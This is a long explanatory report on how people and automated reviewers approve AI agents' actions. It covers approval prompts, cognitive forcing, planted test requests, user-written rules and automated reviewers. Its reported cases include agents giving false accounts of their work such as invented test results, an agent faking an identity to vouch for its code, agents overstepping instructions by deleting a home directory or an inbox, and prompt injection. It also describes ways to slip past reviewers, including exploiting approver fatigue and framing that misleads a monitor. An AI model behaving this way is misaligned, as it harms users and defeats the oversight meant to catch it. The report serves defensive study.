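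When an agent makes the request, the approver also has to consider which channels the agent can write to. If it can send email and post in the company's chat, a confirming message there proves little, because the agent may have written it. AISI's agent, for example, created a false identity to vouch for its code. A phone call or a conversation in person is safer, as is an approval recorded in a system that the agent can read but not change.

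Checking 1,000 payments by phone would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per call, twice as long as the second review. Some people will not answer before the deadline, and if this happens with 5% of genuine payments, about 50 would go out late. A company could reduce both the time spent and the number of late payments by calling only about new suppliers, changed account details and large sums.

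A call-back can establish whether someone made a request, but not whether the request is wise. The team lead may truthfully confirm that they asked the agent to delete old test folders, without knowing that the command ends in `~/`, the home directory. For payments, a call works well alongside an ordinary review because the two fail for different reasons. A forged invoice can fool two reviewers, but it doesn't change what the head of purchasing remembers. If a reviewer misses 30% of frauds and a call misses 10% (an invented figure), the two together could miss close to 3%, the rate the formula gives for unrelated mistakes.

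## Prompts that make the approver examine the action

Second reviews and call-backs take minutes, so they are practical for large payments but hardly for the dozens of commands a coding agent proposes each day. For most requests, the only human check is one person reading one prompt. Whether that person catches a problem depends partly on what the prompt shows and partly on what they have to do before they can answer it.

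### Commands, consequences and justifications

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of damaged files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and covering 13 agent harnesses. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. Failures in the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 reports, including the 31 in which the prompt showed a command without its effect. People write about disasters more than near misses, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail, though they are more useful for seeing how prompts fail.

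The command is the exact text that the computer will run. The consequence is what the command will change, such as the files it will delete. The justification is the agent's reason for the request. For the command ending in `~/`, the consequence is the loss of the home directory, and the justification might be "Remove old test and planning folders".

Approvers most need to know what an action will do, and many prompts leave this out. The agent's justification is a poor substitute because it comes from the same model that wrote the command. In one of the reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but didn't quote the name, so the computer read it as the home directory and deleted that instead. The description "Delete the stray file named ~" would have matched the agent's aim but not the result. Agents are also unreliable about what they have already done. In cases where the agent's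 reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account, such as invented test results, another 11% of the time.

A justification can act as an authority cue even without confident wording, because it suggests that the requester has thought the action through. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised people's acceptance of correct AI advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

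*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked "reasonable". One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed the log, although the cart held only two. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar shortcut among experienced developers, who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

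### Rewriting an opaque prompt

Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex that is hard to read even though the request was harmless. The user had asked for the word "hello" to become "replaced" in a file called `../foo`. Codex asked to run a script of several chained commands, of which this one does the work:

`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

Here `sed` edits text, `-i` overwrites the original file, and the quoted part replaces the words wherever they occur. The two dots mean the folder above the project, so the file is outside the agent's normal working area. The rest of the script checks that the file exists and displays the result. One of the approver's options was to allow the command and stop being asked about `sed -i`, which would also allow later overwrites of other files.

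A prompt built around the consequence might look like this:

```
You asked for:   replace "hello" with "replaced" in ../foo
This will change 1 file OUTSIDE your project: /home/user/foo
                 line 1:  hello  ->  replaced
Undo:            available until you end this session

[Refuse]    [Allow once]    [Show full command]
```

The top line repeats the user's own words so the approver can judge whether the action fits the task. We included the line about undoing because Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners care about whether they can reverse an action as well as whether it matches what they wanted. We left out the agent's justification, though an approver could open it with another button.

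The rewritten prompt helps when the agent makes a mistake. If the agent had written `../*` instead of `../foo`, the command would have applied to every file in the folder above the project. In the original prompt, the approver would have seen only a few different characters in the middle of a long script, while the rewritten one might begin "This will change 340 files OUTSIDE your project".

To produce that line, a program has to work out the effect, because the agent can only describe its intention. This is easy for a text replacement but much harder for `cargo build`, a routine command that compiles a program and can also run scripts hidden in other people's code. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a script that reads the user's SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. Their file system, YoloFS, runs the command but holds back its changes until the user has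 reviewed them and chosen to keep or discard them. Nobody can undo the leak of a secret, so YoloFS stops the script when it tries to open the key and asks the user about it. The approver then sees a request to read a private key instead of an innocent-looking build command. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had fewer requests to answer, which should also slow habituation.

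An email can't be delivered while it is held in a temporary layer, so the approver has to see it before the agent sends it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly everyone was dissatisfied with one task because the agent had sent an email without showing it to them first.

### Testing what the prompt shows

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026). They asked 80 volunteers to allow or deny 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one case, the user wants an agent to check some invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient and file name are fine, but the agent has filled the file with raw invoice rows.

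Twenty people saw only a short description of each action, and another 20 also saw its exact details. A third group also got the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The last group got the same facts as the log, arranged around a statement of the action's consequence, which here was that the attachment contained material from the raw rows and would go to the auditor. A separate program that tracks where each file's contents came from generated this statement without relying on the agent's account.

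| Prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Stated consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

People who saw the consequence approved less than half as many bad requests as those who saw only a description. That difference is too large to be luck, although some of it may come from repeating the user's restriction, which the two shorter prompts left out. The advantage of the stated consequence over the log is much less certain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Giving people the relevant facts clearly helped, and arranging the facts for them probably helped a little more.

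Comprehension rose along with the catch rate, as expected if these prompts mainly reduce comprehension failures, but they don't eliminate them. When a violation depended on a chain of steps, people approved 7 of 30 bad requests in both conditions, with the log and with the stated consequence. In a separate test, the tracking program missed about one violation in ten. A prompt based on such a miss could falsely reassure the approver, and an approver who has learned to trust the consequence line might defer to it much as others defer to the agent. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger but have not yet tested who notices false statements.

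In the last of three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right.

Leaving people to investigate for themselves doesn't seem to work better. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who oversaw agents. They ran tests and looked over the results, but neither gave them the evidence they needed to find a hidden defect. A manager watching them would probably have thought they were checking properly.

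The richer prompts take more time and effort. At 100 prompts a day, the median times in the experiment add up to about 27 minutes with short descriptions and 55 minutes with stated consequences. Rated workload rose from 27 to 43 on a 100-point scale. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous and people behaved as they did in the experiment, the richer prompts would lead to about 190 extra refusals of harmless requests for each extra dangerous one stopped. People who expected fewer dangerous requests would probably refuse fewer harmless ones, but they would also catch fewer dangerous ones. It makes sense to reserve the richer prompts for actions that reach outside the project or are hard to undo.

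Participants in this experiment each judged at most 12 requests after the practice round, whereas the catch rate in Anthropic's trial was lowest after 50 or more prompts. A consequence line can only help people who still read the prompts. Its effect may fade more slowly than that of a fixed warning because its wording changes with the action, but that is a guess.

### Thinking before answering

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion. Doctors use versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants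 saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw its advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly. People picked the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with immediate advice, 27% with forcing, and 49% with no AI, so forcing undid a bit less than half of the harm from bad advice. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no difference to accuracy.

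The researchers also excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because they kept choosing foods that were not on the plate. These participants were probably the most like rubber-stampers. The results therefore show what forcing does for people who are already making some effort, but are weak evidence about approvers who click yes to everything.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who did better when the AI was wrong also tended to trust and like the system less, so a company that chose its prompts by user satisfaction could easily choose the wrong ones.

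Newer results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered hard questions alone, then saw a language model's advice with one of three additions, such as a disclaimer or highlighting of uncertain passages. The additions made people follow wrong advice less but generally did not make them better at choosing when to follow advice, so people seem to have become more suspicious of advice in general.

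Another form of forcing withholds part of the explanation, so that people must supply the rest. In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. The tasks were finding the shortest path through a network and correcting spelling and grammar, where a full solution is fairly easy to check. This fits five earlier experiments, also cited in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. By that standard, a useful explanation of a delete command would list the files it will delete, rather than give the agent's reasons for deleting them.

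The test closest to approving an agent's work had people review plans, which Claude Code's users already reject far more often than commands. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft, and planted an error in three of the plans. Before their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

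People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and those who imagined changes accepted the most. Only that difference was statistically significant, so neither group did reliably better than the control group, which clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues still recommend the question about assumptions. But in a model that adjusted for individual differences, people who got that question had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. Participants rated the question about changes more helpful, although it had the worst results.

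The prompt could show the command but hide the agent's description until the approver had picked what the command would affect, such as "one folder", "the whole project" or "files outside the project". Approvers can't easily decide before seeing any of the agent's advice, because the proposed command is what they have to judge. An approver who picked "the whole project" for a command ending in `~/`, the home directory, would discover the mistake before the command ran. This should reduce deference to the description, and it would reveal inattention and poor comprehension.

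A delay before approval mainly helps when approvers are rushing. Waiting 30 seconds on each of 100 prompts a day would take 50 minutes, and the approver could spend that time in another window. Typed confirmation takes less time if it is required only for dangerous actions. Having the approver type "delete my home directory" instead of "yes" makes it hard to approve the action without reading the consequence. There seems to be no published trial of typed confirmation for agents' actions.

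*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis, putting such friction where it matters most, for example before an irreversible step or when someone has repeatedly accepted the same agent's work. It also recommends watching how people behave after repeated use. The experiments on forcing were too short to show this. Buçinca and colleagues' participants answered 26 questions, split between two designs. With more practice, people can learn to type a phrase or pick an answer without thinking, just as they learn to click.

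### When saying no takes more work

Friction can also discourage people from reporting errors. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas emissions reports. Each person saw ten tables and marked the suggested figure for each as correct or incorrect. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and knew which were wrong. About half of the participants only had to flag an error, while the others also had to type the correct value.

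People who had to type let more wrong figures through but rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but there was no difference after adjusting for personal characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra work raised people's threshold for objecting. A higher threshold is worse for an approver even when accuracy stays the same, because wrongly approving a deletion can do far more damage than needlessly refusing an action.

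Many approval prompts make it easier to approve an action than to refuse it. Approving takes one keystroke and the work continues, while refusing often means explaining what the agent should do instead. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people look for errors and others correct them. A prompt could do something similar by accepting a refusal without an explanation and leaving the agent to propose a safer alternative. This would help people who have a faint doubt and would otherwise let it go, but not people who noticed nothing wrong.

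A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with favourable views accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did and were less accurate, although sceptics rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The study could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways, but people's errors seem to have depended partly on their opinion of the source, as they would if people were deferring to its presumed knowledge.

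The timings suggest that people checked less carefully. They spent an average of 54 seconds on the wrong figures and 55 on the correct ones. If they had noticed the errors and accepted them anyway, we would expect them to have spent longer on the wrong figures. Perhaps a good opinion of AI made people look less hard. Developers who choose to work with agents all day presumably tend to trust AI.

Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to apply the task's definitions. Showing the definitions on every screen did not prevent this comprehension failure. A company that prints "Do not share customer data" above each approval prompt should expect a similar result unless it also points out in the prompt when an attachment contains customer data.

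Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong had no meaningful effect. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help either. Beck and colleagues note that ten tables may be too few to show how typing corrections becomes more burdensome as people tire.

### Being answerable for the decision

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer automation errors in a simulated flying task when they were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. They followed wrong advice less often and missed fewer problems that the machine had not flagged.

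The effect was weaker among professionals. In an earlier experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making some airline pilots accountable had no significant effect in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable did perform better, whichever group they were in. Perhaps pilots already feel responsible for a flight, so a researcher's instruction adds little, or perhaps conscientious pilots both feel more responsible and check more. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* tested 52 students on identifying targets in a simulated combat task. Students whose automated aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among accountable students.

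Accountability reduces inattention, and it may also reduce deference to a machine when people have other evidence to check. It can't help someone who doesn't understand the command, and it could increase deference to people if the approver answers to a manager who wants the job finished. An approver who is blamed for damage but never for delay has good reason to refuse everything, so a company would also have to count false refusals.

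None of these experiments shows whether the effect survives months of routine approvals. That probably depends on whether anyone finds the mistakes. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a developer who answers 100 a day will see about 25 dangerous ones in a working year, and some of the mistaken approvals may go undiscovered.

### Planting bad requests

A company can create more opportunities to check by planting bad requests that do nothing if approved. Anthropic's vendor did this once per tester. Airports do it routinely, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags.

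Planted items work well for measuring the catch rate. If one in every 50 prompts is planted, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see about 40 planted items a month. If they caught half, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, or about five for ten similar developers combined. If one real request in 1,000 is dangerous, reaching the 15-point margin for one developer from real requests alone would take about 20 months, and somebody would have to discover every wrongful approval.

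It is less clear that planted items keep people attentive. They raise the share of bad requests, in this example from 0.1% to about 2%, and allow immediate feedback after a wrongful approval, which real mistakes seldom provide. Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that short bursts of visual search with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible threshold afterwards, when targets were rare and feedback had stopped. But frequent forbidden permissions did not keep students alert in the app-store experiment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, so feedback may matter more than frequency. Beck and colleagues suggest spreading planted items through a task to see whether people notice them, but nobody seems to have published a test of whether this keeps approvers attentive.

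Approvers also learn what to look for from planted items. If every one contains `rm -rf`, they may become good at spotting deletions but miss a command that sends a password to a stranger. It would be better for planted items to vary as real incidents do. Among the confirmed harms and demonstrated attacks that Zhong and colleagues classified, 44% involved overwriting or writing to files, 39% deleting them and 17% leaking secrets.

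When an approver misses a test item, the software could also help find out why. Before revealing the test, it could hide the command and ask the approver what the command would have done. An approver who has no idea probably didn't read it. If they still can't say after seeing the command again, they need a clearer prompt. If they knew from the start that it would delete the home directory, it would be useful to ask why they approved it.

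## Rules set in advance and automated screening

With second reviewers or better prompts, a person still sees every request. A company could instead ask people less often by having them set rules in advance or by handing most decisions to an automated reviewer, like the one in Claude Code's auto mode. In the trial that most directly tested whether people read each prompt more carefully when they see fewer, there was no sign that they did.

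### Letting users write the rules

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. This is the trial that Salerno and colleagues summarise. The agent proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which the paper calls overreach, and included reading the user's bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

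One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. In a second group of 44, a model let some actions run and passed the rest to the person to decide. The remaining 35 people set four rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approving every action | Model screening | Own rules |
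|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. After adjustment, the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than for people who approved every action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1. The 14.5-point gap between rules and model screening is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

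The rules failed mainly because most of them were "ask" rules, which postpone the decision until a prompt appears. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules produced 199 prompts about overreach, and people approved 133 of them. Only 15 overreach actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Model screening also failed when it relied on people to decide. The model escalated all seven overreach actions and only three of the eleven necessary ones, but people approved almost half of the overreach. Blocking those ten actions instead of asking about them would have stopped all the overreach, along with three necessary actions. The prompts used the same neutral descriptions in every group, so people in the screening group saw no warning that the model had flagged the action.

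People who got fewer prompts spent slightly longer on each one but did not make better decisions. Dividing the time by the number of prompts gives about 8 seconds per prompt for people asked to approve every action, 9 for those with their own rules and 12 for those with model screening. The screening group may have taken longer only because overreach takes longer to judge, since it made up 70% of their prompts, compared with 39% for the group that saw every action. The screening group also approved slightly more overreach, though that difference could be due to chance.

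The much higher approval rate among people with their own rules is harder to explain. Some of the gap comes from selection, because anyone who chose "never" for a category saw no prompts about it, which removed the people most likely to refuse. But selection can't explain all of it. Even if everyone with a "never" or "allow" rule would have refused the actions it covered, the group would have approved 133 of the 245 overreach actions, or 54%, still well above 40%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not ask them for their reasons.

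The trial has other weaknesses. The groups were small, the day was a simulation with nothing at stake, and Yan assigned some participants to the rules group non-randomly to bring its size closer to that of the others. The gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, among participants assigned at random, but only 16 of them had their own rules. Some people may also have welcomed the overreach. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few would mind. Without that action, approval rates at the prompts fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before.

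Unlike "ask", a "never" rule leaves people nothing to decide under pressure. In the private information category, all of the agent's requests were overreach, so "never" would have worked perfectly, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. They could not have known in advance that every request would be overreach, and in the other three categories "never" would also have blocked useful actions. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to familiar recipients and asking about new ones. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would settle more decisions in advance with such rules.

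A rule also needs a program outside the agent to enforce it. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete messages from her real inbox. A separate program can stop such an action only if it recognises what the action does. Yan built one that uses a model to sort software tools by their consequences, and tested it on 120 tools. A simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to a person cut the misses to 11%, but the people in the trial approved most of what an "ask" rule sent them.

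### How an automated reviewer decides

Claude Code now uses automated review by default. It starts in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

According to Anthropic, auto mode allows file reads and searches without review, as well as any action that one of the user's narrow rules already allows. It suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip review. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, since developers can normally undo them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the reviewer.

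The reviewer then works in two stages. It first makes a quick choice between "block" and "allow", with instructions to block when in doubt. If it chooses "block", it reasons through the same material before making the final decision. Suppose a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and the agent tries to delete branches from the server the whole team uses. The reviewer should block this because the request was vague, the deletion is hard to reverse, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person.

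Like a human approver, the reviewer has a threshold for refusing, and the second stage raises it. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, the miss rate rose from 6.6% with the first stage alone to 17% with both. With so few cases, the true miss rate for both stages together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

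OpenAI's Codex relies more on a sandbox. When an action needs to leave the sandbox, a separate agent reviews it instead of a person. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have prompted the user under manual approval. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

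Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that users had approved. It therefore wrongly refused at most 0.9% of them, and probably fewer, because users also approve some actions they shouldn't. It denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers sometimes misled it into approving commands, and that it never reviews harmful actions inside the sandbox.

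### What a person adds

In the trial with 1,053 testers, auto mode checked the same dangerous commands, and its catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic also reports how often the person or the machine caught a command that the other missed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
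| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the machine could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points above the machine's catch rate alone (89.0%), but 76 points above the person's (13.6%).

The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Given their overall record, they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's. The dangers that auto mode missed were probably also harder for people to see. Anthropic does not report how many different commands it used, so a few difficult ones might account for much of this shortfall.

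The testers also didn't know that a machine would check the same commands. A person who knew this might look less closely, as students did when they checked circuit boards after a robot. But the testers were not trying especially hard. A person who caught two-thirds of the 116 remaining commands, about the rate of players in scalex.dev's game, would raise the total to 96%. So the table is strong evidence against adding a typical approver but not against adding an attentive expert.

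Anthropic does not report how often either side refused harmless actions in this trial. Its earlier figure of 0.4% for automated false refusals allows a rough comparison, using the example of 100,000 requests, 100 of them dangerous. With an 89% catch rate, an automated reviewer would stop 89 dangerous actions and wrongly block about 400 harmless ones. The careless approver in that example stopped 14 dangerous actions and refused 2,986 harmless ones. The automated reviewer's two rates come from different tests, and its catch rate would be lower if real dangers are less obvious than the planted commands. Yan cites AmPermBench, a test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

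Automated reviewers also have to withstand deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's models in auto mode. Auto mode can explain only a little of that result, because 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest models without a reviewer. The results for Codex are better evidence that a reviewer can help. With the same OpenAI model, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.83% when Auto-review was on.

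### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic reports that auto mode is also associated with less harm in practice. Among the flagged sessions the company graded, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of those under manual approval.

This comparison has a serious selection problem, because it covers only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged. Suppose users run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each cause serious harm. If the systems flag those ten and 150 harmless sessions under manual approval, the harm rate among flagged sessions is 6.3%. If they flag the ten harmful sessions and 400 harmless ones in auto mode, the rate is 2.4%. These invented numbers reproduce Anthropic's result exactly, even though both modes are equally safe in the example.

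Flagging could differ in this way if, for instance, a blocked attempt in auto mode attracts attention even though it did no harm. Users also chose their own mode, and careful ones may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data. To measure the difference properly, Anthropic would have to assign modes at random and count harm in all sessions, flagged or not.

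### A budget for attention

If people's attention runs out, a system could save it for the requests that most need human review. Turan (2026) argues in *Oversight Has a Capacity* that asking people to approve every action can be less safe than asking them to approve only some, because routine prompts use up the attention they will need for a dangerous one.

Turan tested this idea in a simulation with 125 agent actions. A program gave each action a risk score and sent those above a threshold to a reviewer, whose reliability depended on how many prompts had come before:

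reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of prompts so far, and *C* is the number the reviewer can handle before tiring. With a *C* of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 prompts, 60% by the 45th, and 20% from the 65th onward. Sending every action to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending 64% of actions reduced that to 42%, the lowest share for any threshold.

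An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% of routine actions stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it. No people took part, and a language model playing three different reviewers rated how risky the actions were. Assuming that reliability falls steeply enough with each prompt almost guarantees the conclusion that asking about everything is a mistake. Turan acknowledges this and calls for a study with people.

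Turan's reviewer would have caught every dangerous command early in a session, but testers in Anthropic's trial missed about 83% of them even then. The testers got worse later, so a budget might help, but most of the dangerous commands would still have got through if every tester had stayed fresh. A budget could do more if people look harder when a larger share of prompts are dangerous, as research on rare targets suggests. In Yan's trial, raising that share from 39% to 70% did not reduce the approval of overreach. However, overreach was common in both groups, so the trial can't show what happens when the share rises from one in 1,000 to one in ten. It also can't rule out fatigue over a longer session, because nobody saw more than 18 prompts.

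With an automated reviewer, fatigue may no longer be the main problem. Three prompts in 10,000 actions, as in OpenAI's example, would hardly tire anyone. But the person would have to judge an unusual request with little recent practice, perhaps after the agent had failed several times to get it past the reviewer.

Those few prompts could be used to ask users what they meant to allow. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, auto mode had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had consented to. Users usually know whether they consented, so asking "Did you mean to delete the branches on the team's server as well?" is a better use of their attention than asking them to assess a command whose danger auto mode has already identified.

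### Whether a machine reviewer yields to authority

An automated reviewer would be a poor replacement for a person if it also gave in to anyone who sounded authoritative. Several researchers have put language models through versions of Milgram's experiment. In CTech's *The AI agents knew it was immoral, and yet they did it*, the brain researcher Ziv Ben-Zion describes 80 runs with two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi, all in the role of the teacher. The models continued to 450 volts in 79% of the runs. Afterwards, they rated the stronger shocks as less moral than the weaker ones. That 79% is higher than the 65% in Milgram's first published experiment, but he had only 40 participants, so the difference could be due to chance.

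Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026), in *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, tested 11 open models, which anyone can download, with 12 shock buttons and up to five prods. They ran each model 30 times in each of eight conditions. Their results add up to 800 of 2,640 runs (30%) in which the models pressed the last button. In the condition closest to Milgram's, the models did so in 65 of 330 runs (20%), and six of them never did. Three of the smaller models produced about three-quarters of the 800 runs, so the title exaggerates how obedient the models were in general.

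Deleting a model's own earlier comments from the record, including its objections, raised the number from 65 to 105. Threatening to shut the model down if it refused made almost no difference (61 runs instead of 65). Pihlakas and Dagohoy also found that models often refused in the wrong format. The program discarded these refusals and prompted the model again, and the model sometimes agreed. An approval system should block the action if it can't read the reviewer's answer.

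Milgram's experiment is also famous enough for models to have learned about it from their training text, so they may act out the expected result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested for this problem with Asch's conformity experiment. When the instructions presented the experiment as an ordinary task, gpt-oss-120B never followed a majority that was obviously wrong. When the instructions named the experiment, it followed the majority 83.3% of the time. Two other models hardly conformed in either case. Ben-Zion's team made it even more likely that models would act out a role, because they told any model that refused on the grounds of being an AI to imagine being human.

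Most importantly, the models in these tests played a teacher who carries out orders while an experimenter presses for obedience, whereas an automated reviewer judges another agent's action. The reviewer is instructed to look for reasons to refuse, and nobody presses it after a refusal. The shock rates are therefore a bad guide to how often it would approve a dangerous command.

*Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) is slightly more relevant because it varied the requester's rank. Models complied more often with another model's unsafe requests when they had the lower status, though some requests were mild, such as one for a dirty joke. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), many models followed illegal and harmful instructions that protected a company's interests. These results suggest that rank and loyalty can affect what models do, but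 again the models were carrying out requests rather than checking them.

In auto mode, the reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic left in those messages and the results of the agent's actions, the reviewer did worse on the test of agents that had gone too far. Anthropic thinks this happened partly because the agent's framing influenced the decision, though the longer record may also have been harder to read. A human approver would read a false "approved by the team lead" in the agent's description, but auto mode's reviewer would never see it.

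The reviewer still defers to the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* likewise says that its reviewer can approve high-risk actions if the user has sufficiently authorised them. Deferring is usually right, because the agent works for the user, but the reviewer may act on mistaken or false signs of consent. When auto mode recognises a danger but allows the action because an earlier message seemed to permit it, the error is close to a deference failure, similar to that of Hofling's nurses, who noticed the dose but trusted the doctor.

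The problem grows when one agent delegates a task to another, because instructions from the first agent look like a user's orders to a reviewer watching the second. Anthropic therefore has the reviewer check the task when it is delegated, while the reviewer can still detect that the user never asked for it. Some actions also need to be blocked regardless of any claimed permission. Auto mode should never approve sending private code or secrets outside the organisation, and users who want to do so must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

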